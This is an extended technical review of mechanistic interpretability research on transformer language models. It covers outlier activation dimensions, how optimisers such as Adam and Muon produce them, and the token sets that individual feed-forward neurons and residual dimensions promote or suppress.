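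The expected kurtosis for arbitrary axes is 3 because, if each feature in the model points in a random direction, its components along the axes look like independent draws from a normal distribution. Adding and scaling normal variables gives normal variables, so a vector that combines many such features should also have a kurtosis close to 3. Elhage and colleagues measured values far above that, but when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The extreme values therefore came from the axes, not the vectors' lengths.

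They then tested possible causes:

- LayerNorm depends on the axes through its mean subtraction and its gains. They trained a model without mean subtraction and with one gain shared by all dimensions. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more extreme.
- Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help a model to keep large values in separate dimensions. But rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss, and the difference between random starting points was much larger.
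- Limited precision might still matter during training, when the gradients also vary greatly in size. So they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, with a residual kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

The last test also showed that the outliers' alignment with individual dimensions depends on many layers sharing one set of axes. When every layer used the same rotation, the residual stream no longer had extreme dimensions, but they reappeared in the rotated axes in which the layers did their calculations. When every read and write used its own rotation instead, only small traces of the outliers remained, mostly in the early layers.

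That left the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, as the most likely cause. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, but did not test it directly.

### How the optimiser favours axes

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients change about as much as weights with large ones. The direction of a step therefore depends on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 1). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it points 39 degrees away from the gradient's direction. If the axes were turned so that one pointed along the gradient, Adam would step exactly along it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in the gradient's direction whichever axes are used.

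A direct, small-scale comparison supports the suspicion. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum. Momentum averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them for each weight. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made the comparison using GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which isolates the effect of the axes. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, calculates Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. The model keeps its ordinary axes, but the optimiser no longer favours them.

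| Optimiser | Mean kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which rescales weight by weight but has no momentum | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Kaul and colleagues trained the SGD models for eight times as long as the others, so the perplexities can't be used to compare how fast the optimizers learn. OrthoAdam reached nearly the same perplexity as Adam in the same training time. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam and slightly changing the attention formula reduced the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 at positions after the first.

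Adam is not the only cause. Each of the five models in the table used a single gain for all dimensions and a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every token. When OrthoAdam was used with separate gains, the kurtosis was 381, and with LayerNorm it was 188. This fits the earlier result that outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam. Either source of axis dependence, Adam or separate gains, seems to be enough to produce outliers.

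Returning to the ordinary softmax also raised the kurtosis again, to 323, but mainly at the first token. When Kaul and colleagues trained a model for longer with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the mean kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 at later ones. Attention heads often place much of their weight on the first token when no other token is relevant, and the extreme activations there appear to be partly a separate phenomenon.

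The newer optimiser Muon provides another test. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) calls it the reference optimiser for the hidden matrices of small and medium-sized transformers. Muon splits its running average of the gradient into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, then drops the stretch. Lau and Su show that rotating the gradient just rotates the update, so Muon favours no axes.

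However, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* that switching to Muon was far from enough to prevent outliers. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon. The Muon model kept a separate gain for each dimension, and Adam still updated its embeddings. They then tried a single shared gain and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings, which can spread large values across dimensions. The shared gain alone reduced excess kurtosis to 67, and the extra matrix alone reduced it to 703. Using both reduced it to 0.04, and the model remained free of outliers when they extended training to a trillion tokens.

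Users of Muon commonly train the unembedding matrix, as well as the embeddings, with Adam. The columns of the unembedding matrix are the residual dimensions' token lists, so an optimiser that favours axes may train these lists even when most of the model's layers use a rotation-compatible one. Lau and Su propose replacements for Adam that treat the vocabulary as separate items but leave the residual axes free to rotate. These improved the final loss in their training experiments, though only modestly in the smallest model.

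Changing the optimiser late in training seems to have little effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and effectively tied on the other two.

Adam also updates the value and output matrices of attention heads weight by weight, so it could favour head axes in the same way. The experiments above measured the residual stream, so they don't show whether this happens in attention heads.

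### Unequal size is not a distinct meaning

High kurtosis shows that a few dimensions have unusually large values, but not which tokens those dimensions make more likely or whether those tokens have anything in common. For example, a dimension with a value of 50 on every text would raise the kurtosis of every activation vector, but it would add the same numbers to the logits each time and carry no information about the text.

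Real outlier dimensions come close to this. Kaul and colleagues found outliers in the same dimensions whatever the input, and suggested that they are an artefact of the optimiser rather than a representation of anything in the text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found such dimensions in four open models, including dimension 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B and dimension 1572 in Qwen3-Next. They argue that the outliers serve to rescale the other dimensions through the normalisation.

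The gains in their models support this account. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, most gains were close to 1, but the gain of the outlier dimension 304 fell as low as 0.004. At that gain, an entry 100 times the usual size contributes less than half as much to the next matrix as an ordinary entry does. The large value affects the normalisation, but the small gain then shrinks it. Steering such a dimension would change how much all the others contribute, while its own token list would hardly matter.

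Qiu and colleagues also tried to remove the outliers. When they capped all residual activations at 100 in a model with 2 billion parameters, training failed. A cap of 1,000 made the final loss slightly worse. They also added a learned gate after each normalisation, which gave the model another way to adjust the size of its activations. This greatly reduced the persistent outliers in the larger model and improved its performance, even though the optimiser was still Adam.

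This can be reconciled with the work that attributes the outliers to Adam. Normalisation depends only on the length of the residual vector, so a large component can shrink the others whichever way it points. The need for rescaling would explain why a large component exists, and the optimiser would explain why it lies along one axis. A separate gain for each dimension would add a second reason for alignment, since a gain can suppress a large component without suppressing anything else only if that component has a dimension to itself. This reading fits the finding that separate gains bring outliers back even with OrthoAdam, but none of these papers tests it directly.

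Comparing kurtosis between models also needs care. In a simplified case with one very large entry, Kaul and colleagues show that kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a wider model can have higher kurtosis without having more outliers or more meaningful axes.

Low kurtosis is inconclusive too. Elhage and colleagues note that axes could be privileged with a kurtosis of exactly 3 if the features along them had normally distributed values. They consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be absent from most texts. Still, a model such as Park and colleagues', which has an excess kurtosis of 0.04, could in principle have dimensions with distinct roles. And even in the original 200-million-parameter model, at least 1,220 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer had no outliers. Testing whether ordinary dimensions are better units than other directions requires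 running the same experiment on both the dimensions and random directions.

### How dimension 275 acquired its role

A residual dimension can still acquire a recognisable role. In one training run of a GPT-2-sized model with 768 residual dimensions, dimension 275 came to represent uncertainty within the first 600 steps. When this dimension had a negative value and its share of the vector was at its maximum, the model predicted each token with a probability close to its frequency in the training text, which is a sensible prediction when the model has no information about the context.

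Dimension 275's role appears to have grown from a chance starting value. Before training, the program drew the embeddings from a normal distribution, and the most extreme entry for the token "the" was −3.72, in dimension 275. Because "the" made up 3.4% of the training text, this entry pulled the dimension's average over the text down to −0.22, among the furthest from zero of the 768 dimensions.

The unembedding matrix and the output matrices of all layers started at zero, so the first step could change only the unembedding. Dimension 275 was strongly negative at "the", so the step made a token more likely to follow "the" by lowering that token's entry in the dimension's column. It lowered the entries of about 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens. These tended to be common tokens, since a token that often follows "the" is usually common overall.

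From the second step, each neuron learned to push the residual stream towards the unembedding rows of the tokens that came next. Because common tokens now had negative entries in dimension 275, the average push along it was slightly negative. The model had 33,792 neurons, and about half were active on any given token, so these small pushes added up and moved 98% of the activations in dimension 275 further down. Almost every text then had a negative value in this dimension, which strengthened its link with common tokens at the next step. Neurons could later lower the value for ambiguous text and raise it when the next token was clear.

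The model's design encouraged this process because it included no unembedding bias. Such a bias adds a fixed number to each token's logit, so it could have represented token frequencies without using the residual stream.

But dimension 275 shared this role with dimensions 360 and 573. A search for the direction that best reproduced the token frequencies found one with about half its weight on dimension 275 and a quarter each on dimensions 360 and 573, with negative signs for 275 and 360. The three dimensions also favoured somewhat different tokens. Compared with dimension 275, dimension 360 gave more probability to capitalised tokens that start a document, and dimension 573 gave more to tokens that continue a word.

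A chance starting value can't fully explain why the role ended up in so few dimensions. A normal distribution with the same spread in every dimension has no preferred axes, so a rotated set of initial embeddings would have been equally likely. The uneven token frequencies did create a preferred direction at the start, the average embedding over the training text, but it was spread over all 768 dimensions, so something during training must have concentrated it in a few.

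A toy model with two dimensions shows one way this can happen even with SGD. With ordinary random starting values, both dimensions contributed to predicting the next digit in a sequence. When the experimenter instead started the first input coordinate at 10 for every digit, that dimension came to account for the pattern common to all inputs. Those starting values singled out an axis by design. In the GPT-2-sized run, an optimiser that rescales each weight separately could have had the same effect, but testing this would require repeating the run with a rotated optimiser.

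## The token sets that single feed-forward neurons promote

A language model's architecture fixes the axes of its neurons but not of its other dimensions, so a neuron's token list doesn't depend on an arbitrary rotation. Most of the evidence that single dimensions favour recognisable groups of tokens also comes from neurons. Feng and colleagues build on this evidence, but they steer dimensions in attention heads and the residual stream.

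### A fixed ranking with a changing strength

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. The output vector is the same for every text, so each neuron has one fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary. The neuron's value, which varies with the text, sets how strongly that ranking affects the model's prediction.

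For example, if a token's score is 0.5 and the neuron's value is 3, the neuron raises the token's logit by 1.5, which multiplies the token's softmax weight by about 4.5. Geva and colleagues treat any positive contribution as raising a token's probability, but this ignores the competition between tokens.

They also leave out the final normalisation. To check whether this matters, they normalised every output vector in GPT-2 and compared each vector's 30 highest-ranked tokens before and after. On average, the two lists shared about 23 tokens. Normalisation should therefore not change the themes of the lists, but it does change some of the tokens in them.

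Benz and colleagues contrast this per-neuron account with a per-layer one, in which the whole list of neuron values acts as a single key that the matrix D maps to a single output. The algebra is consistent with both accounts, so experiments have to determine whether single neurons are useful units.

### What annotators found in 280 neurons

Geva and colleagues studied the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They randomly sampled 10 neurons from each layer, for a total of 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens for each neuron and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them.

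Three of the GPT-2 neurons had these tokens near the top:

- "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar", "sushi"
- "which", "whose", "whom", "where", "who", "wherein"
- "kg", "percent", "spread", "total", "yards", "pounds", "hours"

The patterns could be loose. For one WikiLM neuron, an annotator marked 24 of the 30 tokens as positions or directions, including "front", "rear" and "upstream", but also "Past" and "Then". Three others related to names, and the last three, including "chin", fitted neither pattern.

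The next table gives the share of top tokens, not of neurons, that belonged to some pattern. The 37% for GPT-2 therefore doesn't mean that 37% of its neurons had a recognisable concept.

| Vectors | GPT-2 | GPT-2, ignoring stopwords and punctuation | WikiLM | WikiLM, ignoring stopwords and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 37% | 36.7% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | – | 22.7% | – |
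| Whole feed-forward outputs | 46% | 11.8% | 39.4% | 19.7% |

The random vectors came from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones. Their patterns were also poorer. In WikiLM, the patterns consisted only of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 4% of the random vectors' tokens fit a semantic pattern, compared with 24.9% for real neurons.

This baseline shows that training gives output vectors a structure that noise lacks, but not that a neuron is a better unit than a random mixture of neurons, which would also inherit some of that structure. The whole feed-forward outputs come closer to testing this, because each one mixes all the neurons in a layer. In GPT-2, 34.2% of their top tokens were stopwords (very common words such as "the") or punctuation, and only 11.8% fit any other pattern. In WikiLM, both figures were 19.7%. So in these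 two models, adding the neurons together hid many of the patterns that the annotators could recognise in individual neurons.

### Promotion in the middle layers, and a test on toxic text

A token can rank first because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. To find out which, Geva and colleagues ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples and looked at the 10 neurons with the largest contributions in each layer.

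When the model's final choice first reached the top of the ranking, the strongest of these 10 neurons added 8.5 to its logit on average, and the mean contribution was 1.3. When a leading token lost its place, the mean contribution to it was only 0.1. It mostly fell because other tokens overtook it, which suggests that neurons work mainly by promoting tokens. However, the 10 neurons typically made up only about 5% of the total size of a layer's contributions, so the remaining neurons could have acted differently. In the last few layers, some of the largest contributions to the leading token were also strongly negative.

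Geva and colleagues then used the token lists to make GPT-2 less toxic. They spent less than five minutes searching the lists by hand for words such as "safe" and "thank", and picked 10 neurons, about 0.01% of the total. They set the value of each chosen neuron to 3 on 1,225 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

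They also sampled 10 neurons from those whose token lists an automatic rater had scored as harmless. Raising these reduced toxic continuations only to 52.7%, so the choice of neurons mattered. But perplexity rose less, to 23.8, which may mean that the second set disturbed the model less. The experiment supports using token lists to find neurons worth steering, but it can't separate the neurons' direct effects from their effects on later layers.

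### Reading the other weight matrices

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* extends the method from output vectors to the rest of a model's weights, mainly in the 24-layer GPT-2. Multiplying a neuron's row in the input matrix by the embedding matrix ranks the tokens the neuron responds to. For an attention head, the same method turns the product of the value and output matrices into a table that estimates, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one promotes the other. The query and key matrices give a similar table of which tokens attend to which.

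The framework also splits a head's product into one term for each head dimension, which gives every dimension one token list for what it reads and another for what it writes. This split is a direct precursor of the claim by Feng and colleagues about head dimensions. Unlike the table for the whole head, these lists depend on the arbitrary choice of axes discussed in the previous section.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and translated the changes in its weights into tokens, which included words that express opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to translate a fine-tuned classifier's weights into those of a model that had received only general training. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified film reviews with 70% accuracy without further training, so the shared vocabulary evidently preserves some of the weights' function.

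### Neurons that suppress tokens

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that promoting tokens is only part of what neurons do. The study compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and sorted neurons by how their scores were distributed across tokens.

One measure was kurtosis, calculated from a neuron's scores for the whole vocabulary rather than from the entries of an activation vector. Suppose a neuron's scores for 32,000 tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so their kurtosis is 3. If 30 of the scores rise to 10, the kurtosis rises to about 10. The kurtosis would be the same if those scores fell to −10, so Gurnee and colleagues also measured skew, which is positive when the extreme scores are high and negative when they are low.

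They describe three types:

- A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew. One example raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew. One example lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron divides most of the vocabulary in two. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

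Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the 24-layer GPT-2, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies of the model and similar in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress groups of tokens.

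Suppression neurons also fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from becoming overconfident. Someone who labelled the neuron from its activity would call it a year neuron and might increase its activation to get more years, but the direct effect would be to make years less likely.

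Neurons this clear may be a minority. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same text as counterparts in the other copies, and almost all of these in the later layers belonged to one of the three types. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed these shared neurons through training and found that more than 80% remained shared at later stages. Removing the shared neurons significantly increased the model's prediction loss.

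### Neurons that act on the whole distribution

Some neurons do not promote a particular set of tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes token-frequency neurons, which move the output distribution towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. The paper represents these frequencies as a direction in the logits, whose value for each token is the logarithm of that token's frequency minus the mean logarithm across all tokens. Moving the logits along this direction makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely.

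To find these neurons, the researchers replaced each neuron's value with its average and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the test while preventing the logits from moving along the frequency direction. If this removed much of the change in loss, the neuron affected the loss through token frequencies.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet raising its activation brings the model's output closer to the frequency distribution of tokens in the training text. This happens because the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. If "the" makes up 5% of the training text but the model gives it 8%, lowering "the" moves the prediction towards its frequency. The token list correctly shows that the neuron favours rare tokens, but one also needs to know the model's existing prediction to tell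 whether this moves the output towards the frequency distribution or away from it.

Confidence neurons, which the paper calls entropy neurons, work through the final normalisation, as described earlier. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix makes these neurons possible by mapping about a dozen of its 768 directions almost to zero. The researchers found them in several model families, including in LLaMA2-7B.

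One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, responds to repetition. The researchers gave the model a 100-token passage twice, which made it very confident the second time. When they held the neuron at its average value from the first reading, the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more certain. Gurnee and colleagues also found a pair of such neurons in the 24-layer GPT-2 with nearly opposite output vectors. One lowers the model's confidence and the other raises it.

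Other neurons act on attention. A head that attends only to the first token of a text adds very little to the residual stream, because its output vector for that token is usually short. In the median head of the 24-layer GPT-2, this vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that increases one head's attention to the first token in the next layer and so largely switches the head off. The tokens this makes less likely depend on what the head would otherwise have added, so they can't be read from the neuron's own token list.

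### The two ends of a gated neuron's list

In GPT-2, a strongly active neuron always has a positive value, so it promotes the tokens at the top of its list. Most newer models use gated networks, where a neuron's value is SiLU(g · x)(u · x). Here x is the normalised residual vector, and g and u are the neuron's rows in the two input matrices. When g · x is large and positive, the neuron's value has the same sign as u · x. If u · x is strongly negative, the neuron therefore subtracts its output vector and promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list.

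In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined such neurons in 12 models, including LLaMA2-7B. The table shows some of their examples from OLMo-7B, whose training data is public.

| Neuron | When it is active | Its value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4737 in layer 28 | "review" is already a likely next token | Positive | Promotes "review" |
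| 4180 in layer 29 | The text calls for a place, as with "here" or "therein" | Positive | Promotes "there" |
| 10972 in layer 30 | "when" is unlikely, but other words about time are likely | Negative | Promotes "when" |
| 10972 in layer 30 | "when" and other words about time are unlikely | Positive | Suppresses "when" |

Neuron 10972 can therefore both promote and suppress the same word, depending on the sign of its value. Skew alone can't determine whether a gated neuron is a prediction or a suppression neuron. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons for their clear token sets, mostly those with the highest kurtosis in their class, so the examples don't show how typical such neurons are.

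Even weak activity in a neuron can affect the output. SiLU falls slightly below zero for small negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.28. For example, neuron 9634 in the last layer suppresses "again" when its value is strongly positive. When "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once", the gate is slightly negative, which reverses the neuron's effect and reinforces "again".

### What a neuron responds to and what it promotes

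Gerstner and Schütze also compared the direction each neuron writes with the directions it reads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons had an output vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 to at least one of their input rows. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached 50%. In all 12 models, neurons in early-middle layers tended to add more of what they detected, while those in the last layers tended to remove it.

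For the other 75% of neurons, the inputs predict the output less reliably, though low similarity doesn't prove they are unrelated. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, yet each has a similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose two input rows detect the same concept in this way.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe each unit in two ways, once from the texts that activate the unit most and once from the tokens the unit affects most, and compared the descriptions. The units included 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once.

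To test how well each description captured the unit's inputs, another model used it to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. To test outputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the unit while the model wrote, then had a judge model pick which of three sets of text matched the description. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, while those based on affected tokens generally did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining both sources usually gave the best results.

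Even so, the best output scores for units in feed-forward layers were only 45% to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Features from the residual stream reached about 66%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make a single unit hard to steer. A readable token list is therefore weak evidence that raising one neuron's activation will visibly change what the model writes.

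They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 autoencoder features from Gemma-2. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader idea than the activating texts, and in another 23% the two descriptions made sense only together. For example, one feature responds to business competition and promotes "war", which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% showed no clear relation. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which describes units from their weights, gives the example of a unit that responds to "on", promotes "behalf", and suppresses "on" and "in". These results don't give a rate for neurons, but they show why a description needs to cover both what activates a unit and which tokens it promotes.

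### Several token sets in one neuron

A neuron's list may also mix unrelated groups of tokens. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed a way to separate these groups. They first looked at neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median such neuron had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. They inferred that neurons with lower kurtosis might combine several concepts.

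Their method searches for a direction that is close to a neuron's weight vector and has high kurtosis, so it affects a few tokens strongly. It then hides those tokens and searches again, for 50 searches in all. They call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. They applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it.

The search rewards sparse token lists, so finding such lists proves little. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore tested whether they could remove one channel without disturbing the others. They inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt for repeating words and counted the tokens the model produced. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, though the effect varied widely.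 This is good evidence that one output vector can contain several separable token sets. The test doesn't measure how the neuron affects ordinary text, where the model never receives the vector in place of a word.

On the input side, by contrast, when Avrahamy and colleagues removed the channel that best matched a text from a neuron's gate row, the neuron's value on that text fell towards zero, while its values on texts that matched other channels hardly changed. Descriptions that combined many input channels also explained a neuron's activity better than descriptions based on its most activating texts. On texts that activated a neuron only moderately, the combined descriptions beat the strongest method based on most activating texts in 63% to 69% of comparisons.

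A neuron can therefore fire for several unrelated reasons, but each time it adds a multiple of the same output vector, which affects all its token sets at once. Increasing the neuron's activation to promote one set also promotes the others. Feng and colleagues make this objection to steering a whole block, and it also applies to a single neuron whose output vector mixes several concepts.

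## Residual-stream dimensions that favour frequent tokens

The clearest case of residual dimensions promoting a known set of tokens involves very common tokens, such as "the", "in" and the comma. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that dimensions with extreme values on most texts push the output towards such tokens in five of the eight models they tested.

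### Finding the dimensions

Macocco and colleagues took 50,000 passages of 101 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model read the first 100 words and predicted the first token of the last word. For each model, they ranked the absolute values of all last-layer activations across all passages and counted the top 1% as extreme. They call a dimension an outlier if its median activation is extreme, meaning that it is extreme on at least half of the passages.

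The models had between 4 and 38 such dimensions in the last layer, out of 3,584 to 5,120. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that their role is specific to producing the output.

Macocco and colleagues calculate each logit by multiplying these activations directly by the token's row in the unembedding matrix, so the activations already include the final normalisation and its gains. Zeroing one dimension therefore doesn't rescale the others. Unlike in earlier layers, a dimension affects the next-token prediction only directly, because no later layer can change its effect.

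### Zeroing a few dozen dimensions

The table shows what happened when Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, and when they set all the other dimensions to zero instead. The last three columns count how many different tokens each model predicted across the 50,000 passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Tokens, full model | Tokens, outliers zeroed | Tokens, only outliers kept |
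|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
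| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

The control for each test was ten random selections of about as many dimensions. Zeroing these never changed a model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. When Pythia-12B kept only 36 random dimensions, it predicted 7,254 different tokens on average, compared with 195 when it kept only the outliers. Its predictions from the random dimensions were almost never right, while the outliers alone gave an accuracy of 4.7%.

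The control does not account for the outlier dimensions being much larger than random ones. Zeroing the 36 largest numbers in a vector removes more of it than zeroing 36 ordinary ones, so accuracy might have fallen regardless of which tokens the outliers favoured. Zeroing the outliers also increased the variety of predicted tokens in seven of the eight models, which is better evidence that they have a specific role.

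With only its outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times, together 41% of its predictions. Llama-3-8B mostly predicted "in", the comma and the opening parenthesis. Mistral-7B's most common predictions were more mixed and included "two" and "large". Predicting common words is a reasonable fallback, since "the" and "a" were the right answer for 7.5% of the passages.

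Macocco and colleagues also compared how often a model predicted each token with how often the token appears in WikiText, using logarithms of both. A slope of 1 means that predictions rise in proportion to frequency. In Pythia-12B, the slope was 1.35 for the full model and 0.74 without the outlier dimensions, so removing those dimensions turned a bias towards common tokens into a bias against them. The slope fell in every model except StableLM-2-12B.

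### A steady push that other dimensions must outweigh

Let cᵢ be the activation of dimension i after the final normalisation, and O the set of outlier dimensions. The logit of token t splits into two sums:

zₜ = Σ(i in O) cᵢ U[t,i] + Σ(i not in O) cᵢ U[t,i]

The activations in the first sum are large on nearly every text. Many of the corresponding unembedding columns also correlate with token frequency, some positively and some negatively. Either kind can promote common tokens, depending on the sign of the activation.

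Because these activations change little from text to text, the first sum acts much like a constant added to each token's logit. When Pythia-12B predicts one of its favoured common tokens, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to that token's logit, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

A model also has to predict rarer words. When a common word would be wrong, the model could either reverse the push towards common words or leave it in place and outweigh it. To find out which, Macocco and colleagues looked at tokens that a model predicts equally often with and without its outlier dimensions, such as "States" in Pythia-12B.

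Whenever the model predicted "States", the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the logit of "the" but only a little to that of "States". The model predicted "States" because its other dimensions favoured it by a larger margin. For example, if the outliers added 1 to "States", the other dimensions would have to favour it over "the" by more than 4, and a difference of 4 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 55. The same pattern held for the other tokens tested in Pythia-12B, and in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B.

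In OLMo-2-13B, the outlier dimensions lower the logits of common tokens, but they lower those of rarer tokens more. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so this still favours common tokens. A search for dimensions that raise the logit of "the" would have missed these dimensions.

The activations of some outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the token the model predicts, so their push towards frequent tokens varies somewhat with the text.

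### Which weights produce the push

If a dimension has a large value on nearly every text, the cause is probably large fixed weights. Macocco and colleagues checked the gains and biases of the final normalisation and the matrix D of the last feed-forward network. They split D into singular vectors, which are perpendicular output directions ranked by how strongly D amplifies them, and looked for entries more than three standard deviations from the mean.

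In Pythia-12B, D's second singular vector had 43 such entries, and 25 of them were in outlier dimensions, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. The outlier dimensions also contained 16 of the 52 extreme gains and 20 of the 39 extreme biases. In Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B, only D seemed to contribute. This evidence is correlational because Macocco and colleagues didn't change the weights to see whether the outliers disappeared.

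A bias is the simplest source of a constant push toward frequent tokens. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) tested this by removing the final normalisation's bias from GPT-2. In the smallest version, the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions it rose only to 0.17, so larger models seem to depend less on this bias. Five of the eight models in the outlier study, including Llama-3-8B, have no such bias and must produce a constant push in another way.

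Kobayashi and colleagues also weakened the bias while GPT-2 generated text. In the second-largest version, halving the bias raised a text diversity score from 0.47 to 0.50, while perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 12.9. In the smallest version, removing the bias completely raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so Macocco and colleagues could see when the outlier dimensions appeared.

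| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500, the model already predicted "the", "and" and "of" too often, although it had almost no outlier dimensions. The preference for common words therefore came first, and training later concentrated much of it in a few dimensions. Fewer than half of the dimensions that were outliers at step 16,000 were still outliers at the end of training.

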